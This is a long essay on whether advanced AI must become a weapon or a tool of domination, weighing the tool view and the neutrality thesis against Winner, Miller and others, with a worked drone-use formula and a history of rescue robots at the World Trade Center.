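# Must Advanced AI Be a Weapon or a Tool of Domination? What Its Builders' Purposes Decide

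## What is the dispute about?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does tasks people need perception or judgement to do, such as recognising an object, steering a machine over rough ground or answering a question. Since the 1940s, researchers and their critics have argued about whether such technology must become a weapon or an instrument of control, and how much its builders can do to prevent that. The argument was first about automatic machines and later about AI.

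Ghost Robotics, a company in Philadelphia, makes a four-legged robot called the Vision 60. After an earthquake struck Japan's Noto Peninsula in January 2024, the Japanese army sent such robots into the damaged area. Ghost Robotics' *Autonomous Robots for Earthquake Disaster Relief* describes them scouting unstable ground and carrying food, water and medical supplies to places that trucks could not reach. That September, the US Army tested a Vision 60 in Saudi Arabia as a defence against drones. The robot carried a rifle on its back, on a rotating turret with AI-enabled targeting, according to *Army Testing Robot Dogs Armed with Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rifles in Middle East* (2024).

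The two machines differ little except in what they carry. An Army manager told Roaten (2023) that the robot was attractive because it could cross ground where wheeled vehicles may not be able to go, and Ghost Robotics credits the same ability for the robot's work in the rubble. Army Recognition's *Japan ground forces test quadrupedal robots in airborne combat drill* describes a later exercise in which the Japanese army, which had used the model for relief work, took it along for combat training.

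People draw three conclusions from cases like this. Some hold that advanced AI must become a dangerous weapon or a tool of domination, whatever its builders want (the inevitability claim). Others think that AI could serve people well but in practice will mostly be used to take unfair advantage of them (the exploitation claim). A third group rejects both claims and holds that AI is an instrument whose social effects depend on the intentions of the people behind it, above all its engineers (the tool view). On this view, engineers who want rescue robots will get them.

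These claims need different kinds of evidence. "Must" is a claim of necessity. It would be refuted if even one advanced system stayed in good use for a long time while people had the means and a motive to misuse it, though a defender can always reply that the time was too short. "Mostly" is a claim about proportions, so a single case, however dreadful, is little evidence either way. Testing it requires counting the uses and deciding how much weight to give large ones relative to small ones. "It depends on whom" is a claim about causes, and testing it requires comparing people who built or used much the same technology for different purposes.

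The tool view contradicts the inevitability claim but is compatible with the exploitation claim. If AI's effects depend on the purposes it is used for, and most of the people who pay for AI want to exploit their workers or customers, then AI will lead to exploitation. The tool view gives reason for hope only if we also assume that the purposes are good.

### The terms

A builder designs and trains a system, a deployer puts it to work in an organisation, and a user operates it. In the Noto case these were Ghost Robotics, the Japanese army and the soldier at the controls. A purpose is the effect someone intends a system to have. Each party has its own purpose, and these can differ, as when the builder wants a robot that many customers will buy, the deployer wants a coastline searched, and the user wants to see round the next corner.

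A weapon is an object that someone designs or adapts to injure people or destroy things. A Ghost robot carrying a rifle fits this definition, but one carrying a radiation sensor, as at Canadian Nuclear Labs, is a measuring instrument (Ghost Robotics, *Robots in the Real World*). *These terrifying robots could be the future of war* (Noone, 2026) reports that drone operators in Ukraine killed a five-man Russian squad with three aerial drones and two ground robots carrying heavy machine guns. People steered those machines from a distance, so they were not autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a further human decision.

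A technology is dual-use if it can serve both civilian and military ends, or both helpful and harmful ones. A language model (an AI system that reads and writes text) can help a student with biology, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* notes that it might also help someone build a virus or break into a database.

Domination means standing power to interfere in other people's lives without an effective check, whether or not anyone uses it. An employer that can read every message its staff send, with no law or union to stop it, dominates them even when it reads none. Exploitation means taking unfair advantage of someone's weak position for one's own gain. A lender exploits people if its software picks out the most desperate applicants and charges them the most. Either can occur without the other, because the lender may have no hold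 over anyone once the loan is repaid, and the employer may pay its staff well and never read their messages.

### How builders have argued about their own responsibility

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), developed a prototype of an automatic anti-aircraft gun during the Second World War, as *Speaking Out against Socially Destructive Technologies* recounts. After the war, a scientist working on guided missiles at an aircraft company asked him for a copy of a wartime paper. Wiener refused, and the Atlantic Monthly printed his answer. In *A Scientist Rebels*, Wiener (1947) wrote that, after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, nobody could regard supplying scientific information as necessarily innocent. He wrote that the scientists who worked on the atomic bomb had ended up putting unlimited power in the hands of the people they trusted least. He thought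 that spreading knowledge of a weapon made its use "practically certain".

That last sentence is an inevitability claim, but only about things that are already weapons. Wiener also conceded that his refusal was a formality, since the company could get the paper from the government. The most he could do was raise the issue in public and publish nothing further that "irresponsible militarists" might use. Fenwick (1947), in *Pure Science*, a comment in the socialist newspaper Labor Action, called the refusal honourable but of limited use. Both were right about this case, because the government already had the paper. A builder has more leverage while holding something the buyer cannot get elsewhere, and Wiener's promise about his future work relied on that leverage.

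The computer raised a harder problem than the missile because it had no single purpose. In a passage of *Cybernetics* reprinted as *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, Wiener (1948) described the fast computing machine as in principle an ideal "central nervous system" for automatic control. It could take readings from photoelectric cells or thermometers and drive motors in response. Such a controller can aim a gun or run an assembly line, and both uses worried him. In a 1949 letter to the president of the American car workers' union, *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther*, he warned about what automatic machinery would do to factory workers, a concern unrelated to military use.

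Armies paid for much of the early research on AI. DARPA, the US Defense Department's advanced research agency, has helped lay the foundations of the field since 1963, according to Everett's *A Protean Technology*, an article in the agency's anniversary publication. In that period J.C.R. Licklider, one of its programme managers, funded an early project on machine-aided cognition. *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's history of government support for computing, credits DARPA with a "pivotal role" but also lists civilian funders, including the National Institutes of Health and NASA, which wanted AI for health care and space exploration respectively. The funding record shows who wanted the research, but not how people later used the results.

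Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, thought an engineer could learn a good deal from where the money came from. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, and people's reactions to it moved him to write *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). According to the University of St Andrews' *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a lecture summary, Weizenbaum objected to the use of AI in some situations and to a habit of mind in which technical reasoning about means crowds out everything else. The book does not deny that AI is possible. He told of scientists who gave the army another weapon while pursuing a humane purpose, which was to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam. They did not think a moral objection was enough, so they proposed a technical alternative, the widespread use of landmines.

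Weizenbaum also said that researchers ought to avoid speech recognition. The University of St Andrews notes list his reasons: it might cost too much even for a large hospital, the Navy might use it to control ships by voice, and others might build listening machines to monitor telephones. He was wrong about the cost, since ordinary phones now take dictation, but cheap recognition makes his worry about monitoring more pressing.

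In a draft review, McCarthy (1976), a fellow computer scientist who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", complained that Weizenbaum was using computing as an example in a much larger argument that the scientific view of the world is morally wrong. He also complained that Weizenbaum made extreme statements and then contradicted them. Weizenbaum (1976) replied that he had set no limit on how intelligent a computer might become. He said he had argued only that its intelligence would stay alien to certain human affairs, because a computer does not grow up among people as a child does.

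Weizenbaum returned to the engineer's responsibility nine years later, in an interview with an MIT newspaper. In *Weizenbaum examines computers and society* (ben-Aaron, 1985), he called the tool view a widespread "rationalization" among people whose work would help to kill. He agreed that a helicopter can be a gunship or can rescue people from a mountain pass, and that in an abstract ideal society nobody could know in advance which it would be. But he argued that engineers could not plead ignorance, because they work in an actual society where the military had paid for most computer research, and where it was "perfectly obvious" to him that the military would adopt something like a computer.

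This is a strong reply to the engineer who says "I cannot know", but it has held up less well as a forecast. Weizenbaum said that every great technical triumph of the previous fifty years, including "coherent light", was used primarily for military ends. Coherent light is the laser, which now carries internet traffic and reads barcodes. He also didn't believe in strict inevitability. He called it "profoundly false" that technology advances independently of human will, and he thought that "if I don't do it, someone else will" could justify any crime. He predicted military use because of how society was arranged, and a different arrangement would have changed his prediction.

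His own career included an example closer to domination than to war. Around 1960 he had worked on the Bank of America's computer system, the first of its kind in the country, and he remembered caring only about technical puzzles such as how to feed crumpled cheques through a machine. Looking back, he believed the computer had let the banks avoid decentralising and so had "solidified power" where it already lay. Nobody can check what the banks would have done without computers, but if he was right, the effect did not come from anything he had wanted as a builder.

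### Who holds these views now

Ghost Robotics gives a present-day version of the tool view in *Robots in the Real World*. The company holds that legged robots are clearly beneficial because they take risks in people's place, that manufacturers can keep them from behaving like the machines in films, and that an elected government should decide the policy on arming them. Ghost Robotics sells to armed forces, so this division of responsibility suits it, though that does not make it wrong. The company also cites the internet and satellite navigation as benefits of military research. Weizenbaum answered the same argument in 1985, saying that doctors who wanted antitoxins would work on antitoxins and would think it insane to get there by way of germ warfare. The argument is also awkward for the tool view, because if a military project ended up guiding civilian drivers, its effects went beyond the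 purpose of the people who paid for it.

Other robot makers place more of the responsibility on themselves. In October 2022, Boston Dynamics and five other companies published an open letter. *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized*, the copy from signatory ANYbotics, promises great benefits and attributes possible misuse to "untrustworthy people". Michigan Tech's *Leading robotics firms say general purpose robots should not be weaponized* (2022) quotes the companies' pledge that they would not arm their general-purpose robots and would "not support others to do so".

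Critics start from funding and institutions. Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024), in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, examined US Defense Department calls for research proposals from 2007 to 2023, concentrating on those addressed to AI researchers, and they treat the funding as a form of enlistment. Khan, Mackenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Whole-Person Education for AI Engineers*, a study in which educators and engineers reflect on their own experience, reject the idea that AI systems are "value-free tools" and argue that they perpetuate existing power structures. Their remedy is a broader education for engineers, which would be pointless if builders made no difference, so their argument is not that domination is inevitable. The philosopher Fabian Geier, in *Should we stop worrying and learn to love AI?*, also rejects the slogan that we need fear "only the hand that wields it", because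 a tool within reach changes what its owner wants and notices, but he expects far more good from AI than from the atomic bomb. One can deny that technology can be neutral without believing that the outcome must be bad.

The exploitation claim has support in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whose entry describes the main data-collection business of the five largest technology companies as apparently based on deception and on "exploiting human weaknesses". But the entry is judging one business model, and the exploitation claim is much broader because it covers most of what AI will do.

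### What each claim predicts

If the tool view is right about builders, changing the builder's purpose should change a technology's effects even if the technology stays much the same. That purpose should also keep shaping the effects after the technology is sold or reused. A rescue robot that carries a gun for its second owner no longer serves the purpose its engineers intended.

The 2022 pledge allows a rough first test. Unitree, a Chinese company, signed it. Military Times' *Robotics companies don't want robots weaponized* (2022) reports that a video of a Unitree robot firing a weapon had appeared in July, some months before the pledge. Martina's *How US military funding propelled China's robot dogs* (2026) reports that Chinese state television has also shown an armed Unitree robot on exercise with Chinese troops. Martina's sources, a former US defence official and three researchers, say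 that Unitree based its most successful designs on work funded by the US Army. So the company's promise did not determine where the technology went, and presumably the American funder's intentions did not either.

Those who deploy a machine can change its purpose even when no sale takes place. In September 2026, El Salvador's government presented its robot dogs as equipment for detecting drugs. Matthews (2026), in *Machine-gun-armed robot dogs appear in El Salvador's Haiti offensive*, reports that two months later they appeared in Haiti beside Salvadoran soldiers, with guns on their backs. No independent evidence shows that they fired.

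These cases count against the idea that the builder's purpose decides whether an AI system becomes a weapon or a tool of domination. They fit a looser version of the tool view, in which the purpose of whoever controls the system decides. This version is harder to refute, since somebody's purpose lies behind almost every use. It offers little reassurance to an engineer who wants to build rescue robots, because someone else could use them for another purpose. It would fail if a system did something that no builder, deployer or user intended.

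If the inevitability claim is right, builders' good purposes will usually be overridden. Once the technology is capable enough and somebody powerful wants it, builders who refuse military work or design against it should end up with much the same results as builders who welcome it. A few armed robot dogs don't show this, because the cases where a limit held seldom make the news. Matthews also describes Undaunted, an Atlanta security company that has deployed more than 100 robotic security devices, none of them armed. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, still warned that such machines could extend police surveillance into places where people live. Because an unarmed robot can add to someone's power over others, the claims about weapons and domination need separate tests.

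If the exploitation claim is right, a minority of AI uses should bring real benefits, and most should give someone an unfair advantage. The unfairness should be worst where people are least able to refuse, for instance among workers who cannot easily find another job. Better intentions among engineers should change little unless they also change who pays for the system or give the people it is used on a way to refuse.

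## Can a technology be neutral until someone uses it?

People who defend the tool view often add that tools are neutral. Philosophers call this the neutrality thesis, the idea that a technology is in itself neither good nor bad and that we can judge only its uses. The linguist Noam Chomsky reportedly compared technology to a hammer, which can be used equally well to build a house or crush a skull. The mathematician Hannah Fry wrote that no object or algorithm is good or evil in itself. Her example was satellite navigation, which was first used to help launch nuclear missiles and now helps to deliver pizzas. *Technology and Neutrality* (Heyndels, 2023) quotes both to show how many people take the idea for granted.

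### Pitt's case for neutrality

Few philosophers have defended the thesis at length. Joseph Pitt of Virginia Tech did so in a chapter of Kroes and Verbeek's *The Moral Status of Technical Artefacts* (2014). He called it "Guns Don't Kill, People Kill", after a bumper sticker from the National Rifle Association, the American gun lobby. Pitt accepts that people kill with guns and that designers often build things to advance their own values, but he denies that the things they build contain those values.

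Pitt defines a value as someone's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, which moves that person to act. Bridges can't endorse anything, so on this definition they have no values. Pitt admits that winning by definition would be cheating, and he offers two further arguments.

In one argument, Pitt challenges his opponents to find the value in the object. Suppose an engineer lowers a bridge out of prejudice. The blueprint gives the height of the bridge and the depth of the roadbed, but nothing on it shows that the engineer chose the first out of prejudice and the second for engineering reasons. The finished bridge doesn't show this either. Pitt sees bricks and pavement, and asks what colour the values are and how much they weigh.

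He also argues that even if products contained values, they would contain too many to matter. A company bids for a contract, a design team disagrees about the options, managers change the result, and production and marketing staff change it again. Each of these decisions involves somebody's values, so nobody can single out one as the value of the product. His example is the F-16 fighter jet, which delights the crowd when it flies over his university's football stadium and can also kill.

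The second argument is weaker. Many people with different motives also write a tax law, but we can still work out that it falls hardest on the poor. The jet is also an awkward example, because an aircraft built only to entertain football crowds would not need missile rails.

Pitt also suspects that people deny neutrality to blame machines for what they did themselves. If a car's brakes fail and it hits a child, he says, the fault lies with the owner who neglected them or with the people who built, fitted or inspected them. He therefore holds designers and makers, as well as users, responsible for whether a machine works properly, which means that some decisions made in design and manufacture still matter after the sale.

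### Bridges, foundries and reactors

Pitt's main target was the political theorist Langdon Winner. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, Winner (1980) used "politics" to mean arrangements of power and authority among people. He argued that a technology can be political because someone designed or installed it to settle a question of power. He argued that it can also be political because it requires a particular political order or suits one unusually well.

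Winner's story about bridges became famous. About two hundred overpasses cross the parkways of Long Island, near New York, some with as little as nine feet of clearance at the kerb. Winner wrote that Robert Moses, who ran the city's major public works from the 1920s to the 1970s, had them built low to keep out twelve-foot buses. That also kept out many of the poor and black people who depended on buses, which limited their access to Jones Beach, Moses's celebrated public park.

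The historical evidence is thin. Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, traced the story to Robert Caro's biography of Moses, which bases it on two interviews, one with Sidney Shapiro, the engineer who supposedly received the order, and one with Lee Koppelman, a planner who had noticed how low the bridges were and measured one with his arm. Koppelman spoke to Caro almost half a century after the event. Joerges concludes that the story is counterfactual, and he shows how scholars altered it in the retelling. In one German article, the parkways became the only way to reach the beaches. Pitt's rebuttal and Winner's *A Baleia e o Reator*, a later preface to the book that reprints his essay, both move the bridges to the Long Island Expressway, which is not one of the parkways.

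How much this matters depends on the claim at stake. The neutrality thesis is that no artefact can embody a value. As Heyndels points out, even an imaginary counterexample would refute it, and somebody certainly could build a low bridge to keep buses out. But an imaginary bridge is no evidence of how often real builders get the effects they want. Even in Winner's version, the barrier worked only because buses were tall and poor people had no cars. If a company had sold lower buses, a possibility Pitt raises, the barrier would have failed with the bridges unchanged.

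Winner had a better case in a Chicago reaper factory. In the mid-1880s its owner, Cyrus McCormick II, spent an estimated $500,000 on pneumatic moulding machines. They produced worse castings at a higher cost, and he abandoned them after three years. By then, unskilled workers running the machines had replaced the skilled moulders who had organised the union, and the union was destroyed. The historian Robert Ozanne found that McCormick wanted to "weed out the bad element among the men". That purpose explains the purchase, which efficiency cannot. But McCormick was the deployer, and nothing in Winner's account suggests that whoever designed the machines cared about unions.

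The tomato harvester is harder to fit into the tool view. Researchers at the University of California began developing it in the late 1940s. The harvester cut costs by five to seven dollars a ton, but each machine cost more than $50,000, so only large farms could use it. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. Two scholars who studied the dispute concluded that the developers had not wanted to concentrate the industry. As a defender of neutrality would insist, the growers who bought harvesters chose to, but the machine's size and price determined which growers had that choice.

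Nuclear power is Winner's example of a technology that may require a certain kind of politics. He quotes the environmentalist Denis Hayes, who wrote that more nuclear plants "must lead society toward authoritarianism". As Joerges summarises the argument, Winner distinguishes technologies that strictly require a social arrangement from those that merely suit it, and arrangements inside the plant from those in the society around it. A reactor needs guards, trained operators and a chain of command, whoever owns it. But Hayes was predicting the effect on the wider society, and he was wrong about at least France, which has drawn most of its electricity from reactors for about forty years and is still a democracy.

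The inevitability claim about AI has the same form as Hayes's prediction. Its defenders would have to explain why AI must change the politics of a whole society, and not just how the organisations that use it are run.

### Looking for values in things

Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, reduces Pitt's case to two premises: an artefact embodies a value only if someone can identify that value by observing the artefact, and nobody can identify values this way. Miller rejects both. He argues against the first that values in technology often work best when people overlook them. For example, some city benches have high bars that divide them into single seats so that homeless people cannot lie down, and most passers-by never notice. Heyndels replies that this shows only that some values are hard to find, and an expert might still find them. That seems right, so Miller's case against Pitt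 depends entirely on rejecting the second premise.

Heyndels attacks that premise through the idea of a function. We can use physics to describe a hammer's mass and shape, but to call it a bad hammer we need to know what a hammer is for. Researchers establish such facts all the time. Biologists found out that the heart's function is to pump blood, and historians use plans and testimony to find out what a builder wanted a bridge to do. Heyndels thinks that if researchers find that an object's makers intended something morally good or bad, and that most people then used it that way, they have identified a moral value empirically. Sea dikes and the Nazi gas chambers are two examples. Pitt is therefore wrong to ask how much a value weighs, since nobody can weigh the function of a heart either.

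Pitt could accept all this and reply that the historian has discovered what some people valued, and that the value is still in the people. I doubt more facts about bridges would settle this, because the two sides agree on what happened but disagree about what "embody" means.

Under Miller's stricter test, an artefact embodies a value if its function is value-laden, if it needs certain physical features to perform that function well, and if nothing else reasonably justifies those features. He draws on the philosopher Eric Katz's study of the furnaces in the Nazi death camps. These furnaces had extra chambers to speed up the burning, and they did not keep the ashes of different bodies apart. An ordinary crematorium would have no reason for either feature.

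Under this test, the bare Vision 60 robot is neutral because its legs help it cross rubble for rescuers, soldiers and radiation inspectors alike, but the rifle turret is not, because it has no reasonable purpose except shooting. This result is sensible, but it also shows that the test reveals little about equipment with many uses, which includes most AI.

Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes, writing in the same volume as Pitt, tie values more closely to the designer. They argue that an object embodies a value such as safety if its designers designed it for that value and its designed properties can contribute to the value in the right circumstances. A sea dike meets both conditions because its function is to keep people safe from floods. A kitchen knife may help keep someone alive by cutting bread, but its function is only to cut. A pacemaker that was likely to kill its wearer would fail the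 second condition, even if its designers meant well.

They also distinguish the value that designers intend from the value the object embodies and the value that people realise by using it. A speed bump embodies traffic safety, but on a racetrack it adds to the excitement. On their account, embodied value is a potential that circumstances may keep from being realised. A rescue robot can embody the value of saving lives even if it never saves one. Following a criticism by the philosopher Michael Klenk, Heyndels adds that tying embodied value to the original designer leaves no room for that value to change. If almost everyone comes to use an invention for something its designer never wanted, Heyndels would allow those later uses to change the value it embodies.

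### What an object makes easy

An object can change what people do even if it contains no values. It can do so through its affordances, the actions that its design makes possible or easy for a given user. Edge's *Technologies Have Biases* observes that guns are much more biased towards killing than pillows, although people have smothered relatives with pillows. The philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek, whom Miller quotes, goes further and holds that a gun turns the person holding it into a potential gunman and the other person into a potential victim.

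Miller has doubts about Verbeek's version because it relies on how the gun feels to its owner. He carried an M-16 for about three years in a non-combat military role, and to him it felt like a heavy broomstick. Geoffrey Canada, who carried a gun as a teenager in the South Bronx, felt like a superhero and was sure he would sooner or later pull the trigger. These accounts conflict, but the affordance argument depends on neither. It requires only that, among people with the same wishes, those who have guns will kill more often than those who have pillows, which researchers can test by counting killings.

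This version also meets Pitt's demand for something we can observe. We can measure the length of a blade or the height of a bridge, and compare what people do with longer and shorter blades. A defender of neutrality can accept the argument, since it does not claim that objects contain values. Pitt himself remarks that people rarely kill with their bare hands. But someone who accepts the argument can no longer say that design makes no difference until the user decides, because design affects what users decide and whether they succeed.

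The philosopher Luciano Floridi makes a similar point in OEB Insights' *On Good and Evil* (2023). He argues that every technology is "double-charged", with some pull towards good and some towards harm, and that designers can make one pull stronger. In his view, people who call technology neutral mistake balanced forces for an absence of force. A ball may lie still because two equal forces push it from opposite sides, or because nothing pushes it. A bayonet can kill far more easily than a child's blunt butter knife, but it is worse for spreading. Some engineers have proposed guns that fire only for verified owners. The bullets would be just as deadly, but fewer people could fire them.

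Floridi is convincing about knives but less so about AI. He writes that in digital technologies, including AI, the good pull is much stronger than the bad, and that they are a force for good "when properly designed". His claim depends mostly on that condition, since almost anything is a force for good if its designers do it properly. He needs a count of good and bad uses to show which pull is stronger, but he gives none.

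The historian Melvin Kranzberg stated the general idea in the 1980s, in what is now known as Kranzberg's first law: "Technology is neither good nor bad; nor is it neutral." The affordance argument gives this a plain meaning. Knowing that something is a drone does not tell us whether it will do good or harm, but a world with cheap drones will differ from a world without them. *On Guns and other Devices* makes the same observation about a society in which guns circulate freely and one that controls them strictly.

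### Two halves of the tool view

The tool view holds that AI is only an instrument, so its effects depend on the people who use it. It also holds that engineers who want rescue robots will get rescue robots. These two ideas conflict. If only users' choices matter, then the engineers' wishes don't, and a robot built by kind people is as likely to become a weapon as one built by arms dealers. If the engineers' wishes do matter, they must have changed something that lasts after the engineers finish their work. That is most likely the robot itself, in which case it is not neutral even before anyone uses it.

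An engineer who built a perfectly neutral machine could still have an effect by choosing who gets it. Norbert Wiener tried something like this when he refused to send his paper to a missile company, and a robot maker does it by turning down a customer. But the engineer has this effect as a supplier, and it lasts only as long as the chosen customer keeps the machine and nobody else sells a similar one.

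The tool view cannot consistently hold both that technology is neutral and that engineers influence how it is used. If technology is neutral, engineers' good intentions are no assurance of good outcomes. If engineers do have influence, they share responsibility for foreseeable uses. Companies are sometimes tempted to have it both ways, crediting their design when a product saves a life and blaming the user when it kills someone.

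Miller gives an extreme example of this excuse. Albert Speer, the architect who became Hitler's armaments minister, wrote that he had exploited technicians' "often blind devotion" to their tasks. He said they felt no scruples about their work because technology seemed morally neutral. Pitt fears that people will blame machines to escape responsibility, and the case of Speer's technicians shows that believing technology is neutral can have the same result. Neither danger is evidence for or against the neutrality thesis, but both are reasons to ask about the builder, the deployer and the user separately.

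### Is AI a special case?

Unlike a hammer, an AI system might contain something that corresponds to a rule against hitting people. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?*, Swoboda and Lauwaert argue that artificial agents, programs that choose actions in pursuit of a goal, can represent moral values. If they are right, Pitt's challenge to point to the value in a technology can be answered better for these agents than for bridges. Engineers could remove the representation and see whether the agent behaves worse.

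Pitt's definition would still exclude it, because he takes a value to be an endorsement and a representation is not one, just as a book about honesty is not honest. The comparison is imperfect because a book does not act on its contents.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, takes a middle position. He defines values broadly, as systematic preferences among options, and argues that living things have them because they need to stay alive. An animal that ignores thirst dies, so evolution has equipped animals to care about water. A language model has no such need. It stops if the power fails and does nothing to restore it. Training on human text, and then on people's ratings of its answers, has given it "acquired preferences" rather than "inherent values". On Heylighen's account, it can adopt and carry out the values of its designers or users, but it has no drive of its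 own behind them.

The distinction may matter a great deal to whether a machine can suffer, but it matters less to the people the machine affects. If a drone reliably refuses to fly over a crowd, the people below are safer whether the refusal comes from evolution, training or a line of code. They need to know whether the preference is really there and whether it holds under pressure.

Heylighen also concludes that we need not fear that AI will want to dominate us, since its makers select it for pleasing users and not for beating rivals. Even if he is right, this is only partly reassuring, because a system that eagerly serves its user will also serve one who wants to dominate others. A system without a drive for power may also still act in ways its builders did not intend.

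Unlike the maker of a hammer, the builder of an AI model can design it to decline some requests. This is a difference of degree, because a microwave oven that stops when its door opens also overrides its user. But the oven responds to one switch, while a model can respond to what a person seems to be trying to do. AI builders therefore have more influence over use than toolmakers usually have, and less excuse for calling their product neutral.

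Builders can also put such decisions into a technology by accident. In 2009 a widely watched video showed a Hewlett-Packard camera that followed a white woman's face but not a black man's. As far as anyone knows, nobody wanted that result. Heyndels argues that such a camera still goes against the value of fairness, and that designers can be to blame for ignorance as well as malice.

### What a builder can change

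A simple formula separates the ways in which a builder might matter:

**total effect = the sum over all uses of (people with access) × (share who choose that use) × (effect of each use)**

The builder's purpose is not one of the three factors, so it can change the total only by changing one of them. An engineer who means well but changes none of the factors does not change the total.

Suppose 100,000 people each own a small camera drone. All the numbers here are invented. Each owner who chooses a use does it once a year, and we score the effects in points, with harm below zero. Some owners never use their drone, so the shares of owners choosing each use do not add up to 100%.

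| Use (invented numbers) | People with access | Share who choose it | Effect of each use | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Filming scenery | 100,000 | 60% | +1 | +60,000 |
| Searching for lost people | 100,000 | 2% | +50 | +100,000 |
| Spying on neighbours | 100,000 | 5% | −10 | −50,000 |
| Dropping explosives | 100,000 | 0.5% | −400 | −200,000 |
| **All uses** | | | | **−90,000** |

More than nine in ten of these uses are good, but the total is still negative because one owner in two hundred does so much damage.

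Now suppose the builder removes the mounting point people use to attach explosives, and the share of owners who drop them falls from 0.5% to 0.1%. The harm from explosives falls to 40,000 points, and the total rises to +70,000. In this example, the builder turns a harmful product into a beneficial one by making one use harder, even though the owners are no kinder than before.

Other changes both help and harm. A heat-sensing camera might raise the value of each search from 50 points to 80, adding 60,000 points in total. But it would also let owners spy at night. If that doubled the harm of each act of spying, it would subtract 50,000 points. The net gain would be only 10,000, even though the camera was added entirely for rescue.

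Then an army buys 2,000 of the original drones and uses half of them, once each, to drop explosives. At the same score, that adds 400,000 points of harm, twice as much as the civilian attackers caused. The builder can reduce the number of people with access by refusing the sale. This prevents all of that harm if no rival has the same drone, but doesn't change the total if a rival sells one to the army instead. A country defending itself against invasion would also object to scoring its attacks as harm. The formula can't settle that dispute, because someone has to decide what counts as harm before using it.

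A builder therefore has partial control over each factor. Price, sales policy and locks affect who has access, until people resell the product or copy it. Design and default settings affect which uses people choose, but so do laws, wages and wars. Range, strength and built-in limits affect how much each use can do. Most of this control comes early, and the people who inherit a design have to live with choices they did not make. Miller gives the example of the New York subway, which its builders could have made accessible to disabled people at the start and which the city could now hardly rebuild.

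The formula also leaves out domination by people who hold power but never use it. If a police force owns a thousand drones and no court can restrain it, people may avoid a protest even on days when no drone flies. A count of flights would miss that effect. To include it, we would have to treat possession as a use and give it a score.

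## What do rescue robots show about their builders' purposes?

If builders' purposes shape what they build, the history of rescue robots should show it. The field began with two disasters in 1995: an earthquake in Kobe, Japan, and the bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City. Robin Murphy, a roboticist at the Colorado School of Mines, had been working on small, rugged robots for exploring other planets. Watching the news of both disasters, she realised that such robots could also crawl through rubble. In a profile by TEES, the Texas engineering agency that later employed her, she called her switch to rescue robots "strictly an emotional response". It was also a professional risk, because university administrators and other AI researchers thought the idea was too hard to be practical.

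John Blitch, a US Army Special Forces officer, took part in the rescue work at Oklahoma City. Bomb squads already had robots, but they were too big and heavy for the rubble. Blitch changed the subject of his master's thesis to disaster robots, with Murphy as one of his advisers, according to *The Legacy of 9/11 for Disaster Robotics* (2016), from the Center for Robot-Assisted Search and Rescue (CRASAR). Blitch founded CRASAR in 2001, and Murphy later directed it.

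### A military programme with rubble in its logo

In 1998 Blitch took over Tactical Mobile Robots, a programme that DARPA had started the year before. Wired's *The New Mobile Infantry* (2002) reports that the programme had an initial budget of $50 million over five years and produced 43 prototypes.

Accounts of the programme's purpose differ. Murphy (2004), in *Trial by Fire*, wrote that the programme's backpack-sized robots were for hostage rescue and military search and rescue, with a clear second use in civilian disasters. CRASAR adds that Blitch had that second use in mind, and that the programme's logo showed a rubble pile as well as a city. NASA, whose Jet Propulsion Laboratory helped build a prototype called Urbie, says the robot was initially meant for military reconnaissance in cities. Blitch told Wired that he wanted robots to do what soldiers "can't do, or don't want to do".

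All of this can be true at once, since the people in a large programme want different things. But this mix of motives complicates Joseph Weizenbaum's advice that engineers should look at who is paying. An engineer who followed it would have correctly concluded that soldiers would use the robots, but would not have learned that the man handing out the money had worked in the ruins at Oklahoma City and wanted something better for the next building collapse.

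### The World Trade Center

Blitch filled in his retirement papers on 10 September 2001. After the attacks the next day, he loaded robots onto his truck, put his army fatigues back on and set off for New York, calling colleagues on the way. Teams came from the robot companies iRobot and Foster-Miller, from the University of South Florida, where Murphy then worked, and from a US Navy laboratory.

This was the first known use of robots to search collapsed buildings. By Murphy's account, crews took robots out eight times between 11 and 21 September and used them four times, to search eight voids in total. With a camera on a pole, crews could see about 2 metres into the pile, but the robots went in 5 to 20 metres. They also entered places that were still on fire or too narrow for a person or a dog. The searches averaged under seven minutes. On one twelve-hour shift, a crew spent 13 minutes searching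 and most of the rest waiting.

Most of the robots came from the DARPA programme or its contractors. But the micro-Tracs, a tethered machine the size of a shoebox, went out on seven of the eight occasions, and its makers had designed it to inspect pipes and air ducts. The Solem, a larger bomb-disposal robot, went out once. It lost its radio link after seven minutes, its safety rope broke, and nobody recovered it.

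The robots that searched the pile started out as tools for plumbing and bomb disposal. Their small size made them useful there, because rescue teams travelled to the site on ordinary buses and had to leave behind any robot that didn't fit in the luggage bay or on a seat.

The operators found several sets of human remains and no survivors. This is a poor test of the machines, because hardly anyone was left alive in the pile, and it makes their success hard to judge. Murphy mainly measured success by whether rescue workers accepted the robots. She admitted that finding remains carried little weight with those workers, who judge a search by the survivors it finds. Twelve years later, CRASAR called the robots successful "by any standard for rating search and rescue tools". That is too generous, since the robots had not yet succeeded by the rescuers' standard. Operators also missed things. One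 video showed three sets of remains, but the searchers noticed only a torso, and firefighters in Florida spotted the others when they watched the tape later.

The builders had also misjudged what rescuers wanted. They had assumed that a good robot would take an order, carry it out alone and come back, but rescuers wanted to see what the robot saw and change the plan as they went. The builders had also hoped that one person could drive several robots, but two people working with a single robot did far better than one person alone.

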